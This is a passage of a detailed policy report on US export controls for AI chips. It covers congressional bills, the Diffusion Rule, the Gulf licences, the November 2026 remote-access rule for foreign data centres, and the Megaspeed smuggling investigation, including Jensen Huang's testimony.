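Members of Congress have tried two ways of taking some of these decisions away from the president. The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have made chip companies offer scarce AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but the final text left it out after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, told Huang at a hearing in December 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million on the campaign, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The January rule keeps part of the idea, the promise that no American order will suffer, but it relies on the exporter's own certification, and BIS can drop it without asking Congress.

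Banks's next attempt, the AI OVERWATCH Act, has got further. It entered the Senate's new defence bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the lawmakers whose consent it needed to be included in the final version. As Faisal describes it, the act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The H200 would be in the second group, so the act would not ban it outright.

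House Republicans released the text of the defence bill on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote on it that week. The bill still has to pass both chambers and get the president's signature, but its prospects are good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The 30-day window may be the weaker part. It is modelled on the procedure for foreign arms sales, in which Congress can object by joint resolution and the president can veto the objection, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale that way.

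## Rules for AI data centres in third countries

The H200 licences cover chips shipped to China, but a Chinese company can use a chip without importing it. It can rent time on H100s in a Malaysian data centre, send its data and programs there over the internet, and download the finished model. The distance hardly matters, because a training run lasts weeks and the connection adds a delay of only a fraction of a second. American export controls mostly allowed this until November 2026.

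The US government has taken three approaches to AI data centres in third countries since January 2025. The Biden administration limited how many AI chips most countries could import. The Trump administration dropped those limits and bargained with individual governments, especially in the Gulf. Then, in November 2026, it issued a rule that depends on who uses the chips in a foreign data centre.

### Why renting was legal

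In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had long taken an export to mean shipping hardware or transferring software or technology. A customer who only logs in to a distant computer receives none of these. This position was reasonable in 2009, when few people thought of withholding computing power itself.

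The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed part of the gap in November 2023 by requiring a licence to supply AI chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or another country under an American arms embargo, even for use outside those countries. BIS reminded exporters of this on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Under the rule, ByteDance could not get H100s for its own data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, unless its supplier had a licence. But in practice a Malaysian company could buy the same chips without a licence and rent them to ByteDance.

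According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), BIS said that, until further notice, the May guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using their chips.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere, with exceptions that depended on the destination country. Most people described the result as three tiers of countries.

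| Tier | Countries | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | No cap for companies with headquarters there |
| 2 | About 150 others, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, Singapore, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, with more for approved operators |
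| 3 | China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo, plus Macau | A presumption that BIS would refuse a licence |

Small orders did not count towards a country's cap. A buyer in the middle tier could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. It had to sign a certificate and tell BIS when it reached the limit. According to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, BIS also wanted advance notice of any single shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s.

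Large orders went through approved operators, called validated end users. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a company from the United States or certain allied countries could get one authorisation to build data centres abroad, instead of a licence for each. In return, it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any single country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company from a middle-tier country could apply for a national version of the authorisation, which allowed it up to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027 if it met the security requirements.

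With these caps, BIS did not have to identify every customer. If Malaysia had only 50,000 H100s outside the approved operators, few would be left for Chinese companies to rent or for smugglers to buy. The rule was also meant to keep most of the world's AI computing power in the United States and its closest allies. For the same reason, it required licences to export the unpublished weights (the trained numerical values) of the most powerful AI models.

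The rule did not take customers into account, so its caps applied to everyone in a country. A Swiss bank or a Polish university faced the same national limit as a reseller in Singapore, even if it had never dealt with a Chinese company. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, although the EU is a single market, and the European Commission objected at once. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided", and Oracle also opposed it. Microsoft accepted the security requirements but wanted the quantity limits removed, arguing that countries in the middle tier would turn to Chinese suppliers. Anthropic, the most prominent company to support the rule, thought the allowance for small orders was too generous, since a smuggler could set up several small companies.

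Companies had until 15 May 2025, 120 days after publication, to comply. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. Morrison Foerster attribute the decision to protests from industry and American partners. But BIS did not formally repeal the rule, and its text stayed in the regulations for eighteen months while lawyers argued over which parts still applied. The November 2026 rule removed most of the text.

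Nobody therefore knows whether the caps would have kept computing power from Chinese companies. The caps would have been much easier to check than a rule about customers, because BIS could have added up the chips in export records. They would also have annoyed many governments that had done nothing wrong.

### Licences for the Gulf

President Trump announced chip deals in Riyadh on the day BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had needed licences for AI chips since October 2023, when BIS extended its controls to a group of countries it feared might pass chips on to China. Both countries therefore had a reason to negotiate with the US government, whereas buyers in Malaysia could order chips without a licence.

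The two main companies involved were G42 and Humain. G42 is an Emirati AI company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and the crown prince launched it the day before Trump arrived.

| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips promised in May 2025 | Up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, under a preliminary agreement that Reuters reported | Several hundred thousand Nvidia chips for Humain over five years |
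| Investment offered in return | American data centres at least as large as the ones in the UAE, within a pledge of $1.4 trillion over ten years | $600 billion, which the crown prince raised to almost $1 trillion in November 2025 |
| Licences by November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s, or the equivalent, for G42, and separate licences for American cloud companies | Up to 35,000 GB300s, or the equivalent, for Humain |

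The GB300 is one of Nvidia's Blackwell products, so these licences cover chips that the US government still bars Nvidia from selling to China. But 35,000 is about a third of what G42 expected each year. American officials licensed American cloud companies first and made G42 wait until November. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had held back licences for months while he pressed the Emiratis to settle their investments in the United States.

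The Commerce Department does not publish deliveries or individual licences, which are confidential under the 2018 export control act. The best figures for what has arrived come from Microsoft, which said in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under Biden-era licences. It said it also had a new licence for GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. Measured by TPP, the two figures add up to about 26,000 H100s. G42 planned to open the first 200 megawatts of its Abu Dhabi campus in 2026. The whole campus is supposed to reach 5 gigawatts, enough for roughly 2.5 million Nvidia B200s.

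The Commerce Department said that G42 and Humain had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. Under the broad terms that are known, the UAE agreed to bring its own export rules closer to the American ones, and American companies were to run most of the computing power on the Abu Dhabi campus. G42 had already removed Huawei equipment from its systems under American pressure before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

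David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defended the deals by pointing out that a modern AI server rack weighs about two tons, so nobody can smuggle one in a suitcase, and an inspector can visit the data centre and count the racks. He also argued that if the United States turned the Gulf states away, Huawei would supply them. Counting racks is a good way to detect smuggling, but it can't show whether a Chinese company is renting them remotely. To find that out, the US government has to rely on the operator's customer records, and it can hold American companies to account for those more easily than it can G42. The early preference for American operators was therefore sensible on security grounds, whatever other motives there were.

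The investment terms are harder to defend on those grounds, because building a data centre in Texas with Emirati money does not make the one in Abu Dhabi safer. Bargaining in private also raises suspicion that the deals include undisclosed terms. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, days before the January 2025 inauguration. The White House denied any connection with the chip deals.

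The method also did not address Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies were renting computing power on a large scale and companies could still import chips freely. Officials drafted a rule for Malaysia and Thailand in July 2025, but BIS did not issue it.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It controls chips for any foreign data centre that serves Chinese companies on a large scale, and it requires licences for five countries that previously needed none. It also makes some changes for foundries. The text calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout because an executive order requires it.

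The control on data centres is a new section of the regulations, § 744.24. An exporter needs a licence if all of the following are true:

1. It is sending AI chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre abroad. Reselling chips from one foreign country to another counts, and so does transferring them within a country.
2. It knows that the data centre will give computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies with headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, or with an ultimate parent there. That includes China and Hong Kong.
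3. That computing power comes to more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate.

"Knowledge" in these regulations includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot avoid the rules by choosing not to ask. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid them either because, as Morrison Foerster explain, the usual allowance for foreign goods with few American parts does not apply here.

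The threshold equals about 760 H100s (12,000,000 divided by 15,800) or about 330 of the newer B200s. Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72, so five racks would exceed the threshold. That is a small installation, since 760 H100s need about a megawatt of power with cooling, and a large data centre in Johor uses a hundred times that.

A cluster of 760 chips, which stays below the threshold, could still do useful work. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. That would take five months on 760 chips, compared with about two months on the 2,048 that DeepSeek used. The rule hinders the largest training runs, which now use more than a hundred times as many chips as the threshold allows. But a company willing to wait five months could stay below the limit and train a model like V3, which was among the best in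 the world at the end of 2024.

TPP measures speed rather than the amount of work done. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for one day therefore exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year does not, even though it gets more than 250 times as much computing.

To prevent companies from getting round the limit by serving a customer from several sites, the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", meaning facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data among themselves so that they work as one. A digital connection is enough to link them. Almost all cloud companies connect their data centres somehow, but it is unclear how close the connection must be. Morrison Foerster advise clients to consider commenting on this part of the rule before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

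Companies do not need a licence for one large use, commercial recommender systems, which pick the next video on a social media app or the next product in an online shop. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters a great deal to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on such a system. But a customer can also use the same chips to train a language model, and the data centre operator may not be able to tell which the customer is doing.

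BIS will consider all other applications case by case. That is more lenient than the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' own sites abroad, so a Chinese company should have a better chance of renting 2,000 H100s in Malaysia than of buying them for its own site there.

### Data centres that already serve Chinese companies

BIS had legal difficulty covering existing services because it regulates exports and transfers, and a chip that has stayed in Johor since 2024 is not being exported or transferred. The rule covers most future cases by treating a change of use as a transfer. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later offers Chinese customers use of them above the threshold, its operator needs a licence at that point, even if it bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with an American company.

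A data centre that was already serving Chinese companies before the rule must still obtain a licence. BIS gives it 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to do so or "face future export restrictions". These restrictions would cut off the operator's supply of new chips, a serious threat to a business that must replace its hardware every few years. The wording may also reflect doubt about whether BIS could penalise the operator for chips it already has. Morrison Foerster call several of the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable".

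The deadline is for obtaining a licence, so applying in time may not be enough. It also falls only four weeks after the comment period ends, which leaves BIS little time to fix any problems that commenters identify.

### The five countries

The other main provision requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. There are no national caps, so in principle BIS could license any number of chips for a country, or none.

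Buyers that are headquartered in the United States or have an American ultimate parent do not need this licence as long as the exporter reports the transactions. Microsoft can therefore continue to equip its Malaysian data centres. A Japanese or German company building a data centre there needs a licence, although Japan and Germany were in the top tier of the Diffusion Rule.

The exclusion does not apply to § 744.24. An American cloud company in Johor needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI lab, just as a Malaysian company does.

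### A data centre with Chinese and other customers

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company runs 2,000 H100s in Johor and rents 800 to a Chinese AI lab, 700 to a Japanese carmaker and 500 to a Malaysian bank. The whole site has a TPP of 31.6 million, but the threshold applies only to the Chinese lab's share. At 15,800 per H100, that share is 12.64 million, which is slightly over the threshold. If the arrangement began before the rule, the operator must have a licence by 17 February.

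The operator could instead take 50 chips back from the lab. The remaining 750 would total 11.85 million TPP, so § 744.24 would no longer apply. The operator would lose little, and the lab would lose only 6% of its computing power.

Suppose the operator has another site in nearby Batam, Indonesia, where the same lab rents 300 H100s. If the two sites share workloads, the lab has 1,050 chips in linked data centres, totalling 16.6 million TPP, and the operator needs a licence again. If the operator keeps the sites separate, each is under the limit. The lab could also rent 750 chips from each of four unconnected companies. It would then have more computing power than DeepSeek used for V3, though it could not easily combine the sites to train one model.

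It is less clear whether an operator with two Chinese tenants, each with 400 chips, is over the limit, because BIS's explanation of the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Under the first wording, each tenant counts separately and is below the limit, with 6.3 million TPP. Under the second, the operator adds the two together and is over it. A careful operator would add them, at least until BIS clarifies the wording.

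If the operator exceeds the limit, its other customers are affected too. The licence requirement covers chips bound for a data centre that provides such access, so a new shipment meant for the Japanese carmaker would apparently also need a licence under § 744.24. In Malaysia the operator needs a licence for that shipment anyway, because the operator is not American. In Japan it would not otherwise need one, so a single large Chinese customer could bring a whole data centre there under American licensing. Operators therefore have a strong reason to put Chinese customers in separate buildings on separate networks, or to stop serving them.

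### The bills in Congress

The rule covers only overseas data centres. A chip in Virginia has not left the country, so BIS has no export to regulate if an American cloud company rents it to a customer in Shanghai. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed requiring American cloud companies to check their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained a large model, but it never finalised the proposal.

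The Remote Access Security Act would fill this gap by letting BIS control remote access to chips. A foreigner using a controlled chip over a network could then need a licence, much as an importer does, wherever the chip was. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024 and another in the next Congress, in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The second bill then went to the Senate.

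Such a law would also give the November rule a firmer legal basis. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS based the rule on its existing powers under the 2018 act. An operator could argue that Congress would not be debating a bill to regulate remote access if BIS already had that power. BIS could answer that it is regulating chips by their end use, which it has done for decades. A court may never decide the question, because the 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the usual kinds of lawsuit against agencies, and few companies want to challenge the office that decides on their licences.

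### Who gains and who loses

American cloud companies fare best under these rules. They can still import chips into the five countries without a licence, while their local, Japanese and European competitors have to wait for one. This gives the American companies an advantage with customers who need computing power by a certain date. They lose some Chinese business, but at present they can probably rent the same chips to other customers.

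Independent operators, especially those that built for Chinese tenants, have the most to lose. They now have to investigate who ultimately owns each customer, and they need BIS's permission to expand even if they have no Chinese customers. Compliance lawyers also cost more per data centre for a Malaysian company with two than for a large cloud company that can spread the expense over hundreds.

Chinese AI companies lose their easiest legal route to Blackwell chips. They can still rent below the threshold, use the exemption for recommender systems, apply for licences through the companies they rent from, or rent inside the United States if an American company accepts them as customers. They can also use Huawei's chips and any H200s that Chinese officials let in. None of these options fully replaces a large cluster in Johor. The rule is less clearly a loss for the Chinese government, since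 it pushes companies towards the domestic suppliers that officials have been trying to build up.

Nvidia loses customers, though perhaps not much revenue for now. Limited supplies of memory and packaging restrict how many chips it can make, so it can sell a chip that BIS keeps out of Malaysia to a buyer in Texas. The revenue loss could grow if chip supply caught up with demand. Nvidia would also have reason to worry if operators outside the United States decided that American chips came with too many conditions, which was Microsoft's argument against the Diffusion Rule.

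### The dispute in Washington

Before the rule came out, senior officials had argued for months over the narrower question of whether to restrict particular companies suspected of passing Nvidia's chips to China, above all Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) draws on six people who had been briefed on the discussions or had heard them. These people said that Trump approved action in May, in August and again on 5 November, but that Lutnick and his export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, resisted carrying it out.

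The November decision followed a meeting in the White House Situation Room. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted restrictions, as did the defence secretary, the trade representative and Marco Rubio, who is both secretary of state and national security adviser. Only Lutnick opposed them, warning Trump that they would "start a trade war with China". Trump called Elon Musk, who sided with the majority, and told the officials to go ahead. Lutnick then offered to come back with options.

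The Commerce Department disputes part of this. Its spokesperson said that no such conversation between Bessent and Lutnick had taken place (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*). But Bessent made the disagreement public two days later. He said that the Treasury, supported by the defence and state departments, had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed "for months", but that only Commerce could do it: "Commerce has the pen" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*).

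That is a simplification. Curi and Caputo point out that a committee that also includes the state, defence and energy departments decides which companies go on the Entity List, the US government's main export blacklist. But Commerce leads the committee, and no company had been added to the list in more than a year.

BIS released the rule on 15 November, ten days after the Situation Room meeting. That meeting helps to explain why the BIS announcement attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Commerce may have been giving credit, but it seems more likely that it wanted to make clear whose idea the rule was. Because BIS has the engineers and the licensing records, hurried drafting elsewhere would help to explain loose wording such as "an entity" and "companies".

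The side that won the argument over the rule does not control how it is applied. BIS decides licence applications case by case, which leaves it plenty of room to be generous or strict. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, can also add countries, and the Treasury has no formal part in that decision. He could follow the rule exactly and still approve most of what operators ask for.

### Malaysia and Singapore respond

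Malaysia has the most at stake, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Data-centre and cloud investment came to 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026, but Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, reports that projects that rely on demand from Chinese AI companies are now at risk.

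Lenders reacted before BIS had published any new controls. On 13 November bankers said that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stopped (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). They already knew about the smuggling investigation and expected new controls. Share prices fell after BIS published the rule. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) relays a report that shares in MN Holdings, a contractor that works on data centres, fell by as much as 19% during trading on 17 November.

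The Malaysian government was cooperative at first. On 18 November, the day before the rule was due to take effect, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators should comply. He also asked the US government to explain the licensing requirements and how they apply to data centres that serve third parties (The Star, 2026, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*). The government planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had official word from Washington (Malaysiakini, 2026, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*).

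By 1 December the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, had taken a firmer position. He accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports. The rule does nearly the reverse, since it exempts only American companies from the licence for Malaysia. Anwar cannot change that, because American jurisdiction applies to the chip wherever the investor comes from. But he can decide how much his officials help BIS check on a Chinese-backed data centre.

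Singapore said less about the rule, which it was reviewing in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

The US government warns in the rule that countries tolerating evasion may face import restrictions, further licence requirements for chips or a lower standing in the American export control system. These are strong threats against trading partners, and carrying them out could hurt the American cloud companies that have built data centres there.

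### Can BIS enforce it?

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) fairly objects that BIS justifies its choice of countries by the risk of diversion but gives no country-by-country account of the evidence. BIS also does not show how much of the problem new licences would solve, or how much it could solve by enforcing the existing rules better. The choice of Singapore and Malaysia is easy to understand, given the smuggling investigation and the size of their data-centre industries, but the case for Brazil is much less obvious. Without published evidence, Brazil cannot tell what it would have to do to get off the list.

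The customer records that BIS relies on may also fail to show who is really renting the chips. A Chinese lab can rent through a new company in Singapore with a local director, and that company can rent through another. The rule requires exporters and data centres to look for hidden owners. Diligent operators will find some of them, but an operator with unused capacity and a loan to repay has less reason to look hard.

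BIS has few people to check on them. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, and its licensing staff already had a large backlog. They now have to deal with every non-American buyer of AI chips in five more countries, and with any data centre in the world that wants to keep a large Chinese customer after 17 February.

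## The Megaspeed investigation and tracking chips after sale

Every rule about where an AI chip may go depends on somebody knowing where it is. Nvidia often doesn't know where a chip is after a server maker buys it, and BIS knows even less. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, is the best-known example. It received Nvidia products worth billions of dollars, and American officials have been investigating it since 2024. As of early December 2026, no authority had said publicly whether any of those chips went to China.

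### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed split off from a Chinese video-game company in 2023 and soon became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that it had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products. Two months later Bloomberg put the total at $4.6 billion or more, for at least 136,000 chips, over half of them Blackwells.

Running and cooling 136,000 chips would take roughly 200 megawatts, so an investigator could check whether Megaspeed's data centres used enough electricity to account for the chips delivered. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates power monitoring as ready to use for rough detection, though the method cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. It would reveal that half the chips were missing, but it is too imprecise to detect the loss of fifty.

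The investigators also have to establish whether Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China without a licence, which would have been illegal, or kept them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese companies, which was mostly legal until the November 2026 rule. Either way, the customers would be Chinese, so finding Chinese customers does not prove diversion.

### Two years of investigation

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described the Megaspeed investigation in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce began investigating in 2024 after noticing signs of possible diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. BIS agents inspected Megaspeed's premises that month with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department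 then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Commerce paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Regulators often pause inquiries to avoid interfering with a criminal case, so the pause is not evidence that anyone suppressed the matter. But the pause left Megaspeed off the Entity List for well over a year after the inspection. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats gave Lutnick until 1 December to provide records showing whether officials had halted the inquiry and whether Nvidia had contacted the investigators.

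The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police found no offence but warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning to the country, and that inquiries there continue. A US Justice Department official said on 3 December that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia or Jensen Huang, but the official did not clear Megaspeed.

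It is still unclear how much Commerce told Nvidia. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which states that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. According to *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026), Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed and stopped sales voluntarily. Senator Tim Scott has asked Lutnick for a list of every such letter since January 2025. If BIS sent none about Megaspeed, that would help Nvidia's defence and weaken Lutnick's position. But the request for sales records in May 2025 was itself a hint, and Nvidia blocked Megaspeed a month later.

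Accounts differ on when Nvidia blocked Megaspeed. The joint statement and Nvidia both give June 2025, but Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House investigators that he directed the company to block Megaspeed in October 2025, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The dates could both be right if Nvidia acted in two steps. The gap matters because a chip delivered in September 2025 would have reached a customer that Nvidia already had reason to doubt.

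Teter also said that Nvidia had blocked other companies linked to Alice Huang since November, but might not have told the server makers that supply Southeast Asia. A company that Nvidia refuses to sell to can still get Nvidia chips inside another firm's servers.

### What Jensen Huang told Congress

Two House committees questioned Huang under oath for more than 11 hours on 1 December 2026. He testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee two days later.

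Huang's main admission at the Senate hearing was about smuggling in general. He told Scott that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*), although in 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He said the diversion happened further down the supply chain, after server makers had bought the chips. Republicans and Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee agree that he had already changed his position in the private interview.

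Huang admitted much less about Megaspeed, but his wording changed within two days. In his prepared statement for the House, he said that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". His written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), replaced this claim about Megaspeed's conduct with one about his own past belief, saying that he "did not believe" it was diverting chips. He added that recent reports had raised more questions.

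Jensen Huang could not tell the House committees how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what revenue it had earned, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). He said that Teter was responsible for export compliance and customer checks. The committee's Republican majority wrote that summary and chose the answers that looked worst. The majority also counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and accused him of "willful blindness" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The chief executive of so large a company may well not know one customer's order total, but it is harder to explain why he did not look it up in the 27 days he had to prepare.

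Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said in her opening statement that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had lied to the public and to investors, and "perhaps" to regulators, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). No court or agency has found that he did.

Huang's personal relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, is relevant to the inquiry mainly because of a meeting in 2025. Teter said he learned by email that the two of them had discussed Singapore's investigation of her with two senior Nvidia executives and a Megaspeed lawyer. He understood that Nvidia's executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". Teter raised the matter with Kessler, the head of BIS, who referred him to enforcement officials. They replied that it would be "highly unusual" to discuss a continuing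 investigation. Asked whether Huang had wanted this done as a favour to her, Teter said that one "must consider the possibility". By his account, the officials disclosed nothing, so there is no sign that his request changed the investigation.

Teter also said that around early 2026 Kessler sent him draft security conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 to China. Teter passed them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, collected their edits and presented their position on a call with several American agencies. This suggests that BIS relied on the seller, which wanted the deal to go through, to find out what the buyers would agree to. The committee's summary describes the exchange as Chinese military companies helping to write American security rules, which is an overstatement because BIS did not have to accept any of the edits.

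### What a seller has to know

Whether a sale breaks American export law often depends on what the seller knew or thought highly probable. Officials can infer such knowledge from "conscious disregard" of known facts or "willful avoidance" of facts. A wilful violation is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction.

Under BIS's guidance, if an order raises a "red flag", the exporter must investigate and resolve it before shipping. One red flag for AI chips is a data centre that cannot show it has enough electricity to run them. If there are no red flags and no specific rule applies, the exporter has no duty to verify what the customer says.

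This gives a seller mixed incentives. Ignoring an obvious warning is legally risky, because prosecutors can treat it as knowledge of a violation. But looking for new warnings can create problems that the seller would otherwise avoid. Suppose Nvidia sends staff to a customer's data centre and they cannot find some of the chips. Nvidia then has to resolve a red flag, has a written record of it and may lose the customer. If it concludes that someone has diverted the chips, it is also barred from servicing them, because the regulations forbid dealing in goods that one knows are involved in a violation.

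Selling through server makers puts Nvidia further from the end users of its chips. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang replied that the end users were "not my customers" and called identifying them "a real problem for the world". That is a fair description of the trade, but Nvidia also benefits from this distance, because a company that never deals with the end user sees fewer red flags.

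Huang's central denial only partly addresses this standard. He told the Senate it was his "belief" that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed" was diverting them. But a seller can break the rules without believing that its customer is a smuggler, if it knows this is highly probable and chooses not to find out. Teter's testimony raises the same issue, since he indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Among 136,000 chips, 50 could be a counting error, but they would also be worth around $2 million and have the computing power of more than 100 H100s.

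An "is informed" letter removes most of this uncertainty, because a company that has received one cannot claim ignorance about that customer. BIS could change a seller's incentives by sending such letters earlier, but an early letter may alert the suspect, and BIS would have to act on suspicion rather than proof.

### How many chips, and who is looking for them

Nobody has a reliable count of diverted chips. The best-known estimate comes from a June 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation. They estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They relied largely on press reports of individual operations and had to judge how much of the trade those reports had missed, which explains most of the range.

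Epoch AI later estimated the cumulative total through 2025 at about 660,000 H100s' worth of computing power, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This estimate is not directly comparable because it covers several years and counts a Blackwell chip as more than one H100. Even the low end of the range would add substantially to the computing power Chinese companies own legally.

Sales records provide a rough check on Grunewald and Fist's median estimate. The Financial Times found in July 2025 that Chinese distributors had sold at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in three months. At $35,000 each, that would be about 29,000 chips, or 114,000 a year at the same rate, which is close to the median. Smuggled chips sell at a premium, so the actual number sold for $1 billion was probably lower, but the Financial Times counted only the sales it could document.

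Court cases give a firmer minimum for the scale of smuggling, though the charges are allegations until a court convicts. According to the joint statement, 17 defendants in six investigations have been charged in connection with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. In one case, from March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, but not the company itself, over about $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia.

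The same statement describes an eighteen-fold rise in export-control penalties over the Biden administration. What the two departments were comparing is unclear, because BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate alone $300 million in 2023, and eighteen times that would be $5.4 billion.

BIS has fewer than 600 employees, and Congress gave it about $191 million in 2025 and $235 million for 2026. These resources have to cover controls on aircraft parts, machine tools, chemicals and thousands of other goods as well as chips. Bloomberg's figure for Megaspeed's purchases is about 20 times the 2026 budget. BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but did not inspect it until June 2025, even though Singapore cooperated.

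More inspectors would help, but in-person inspections are slow and cannot show where the chips will be months later. This is the main argument for having the chips report their own location.

### Timing a signal to find a chip

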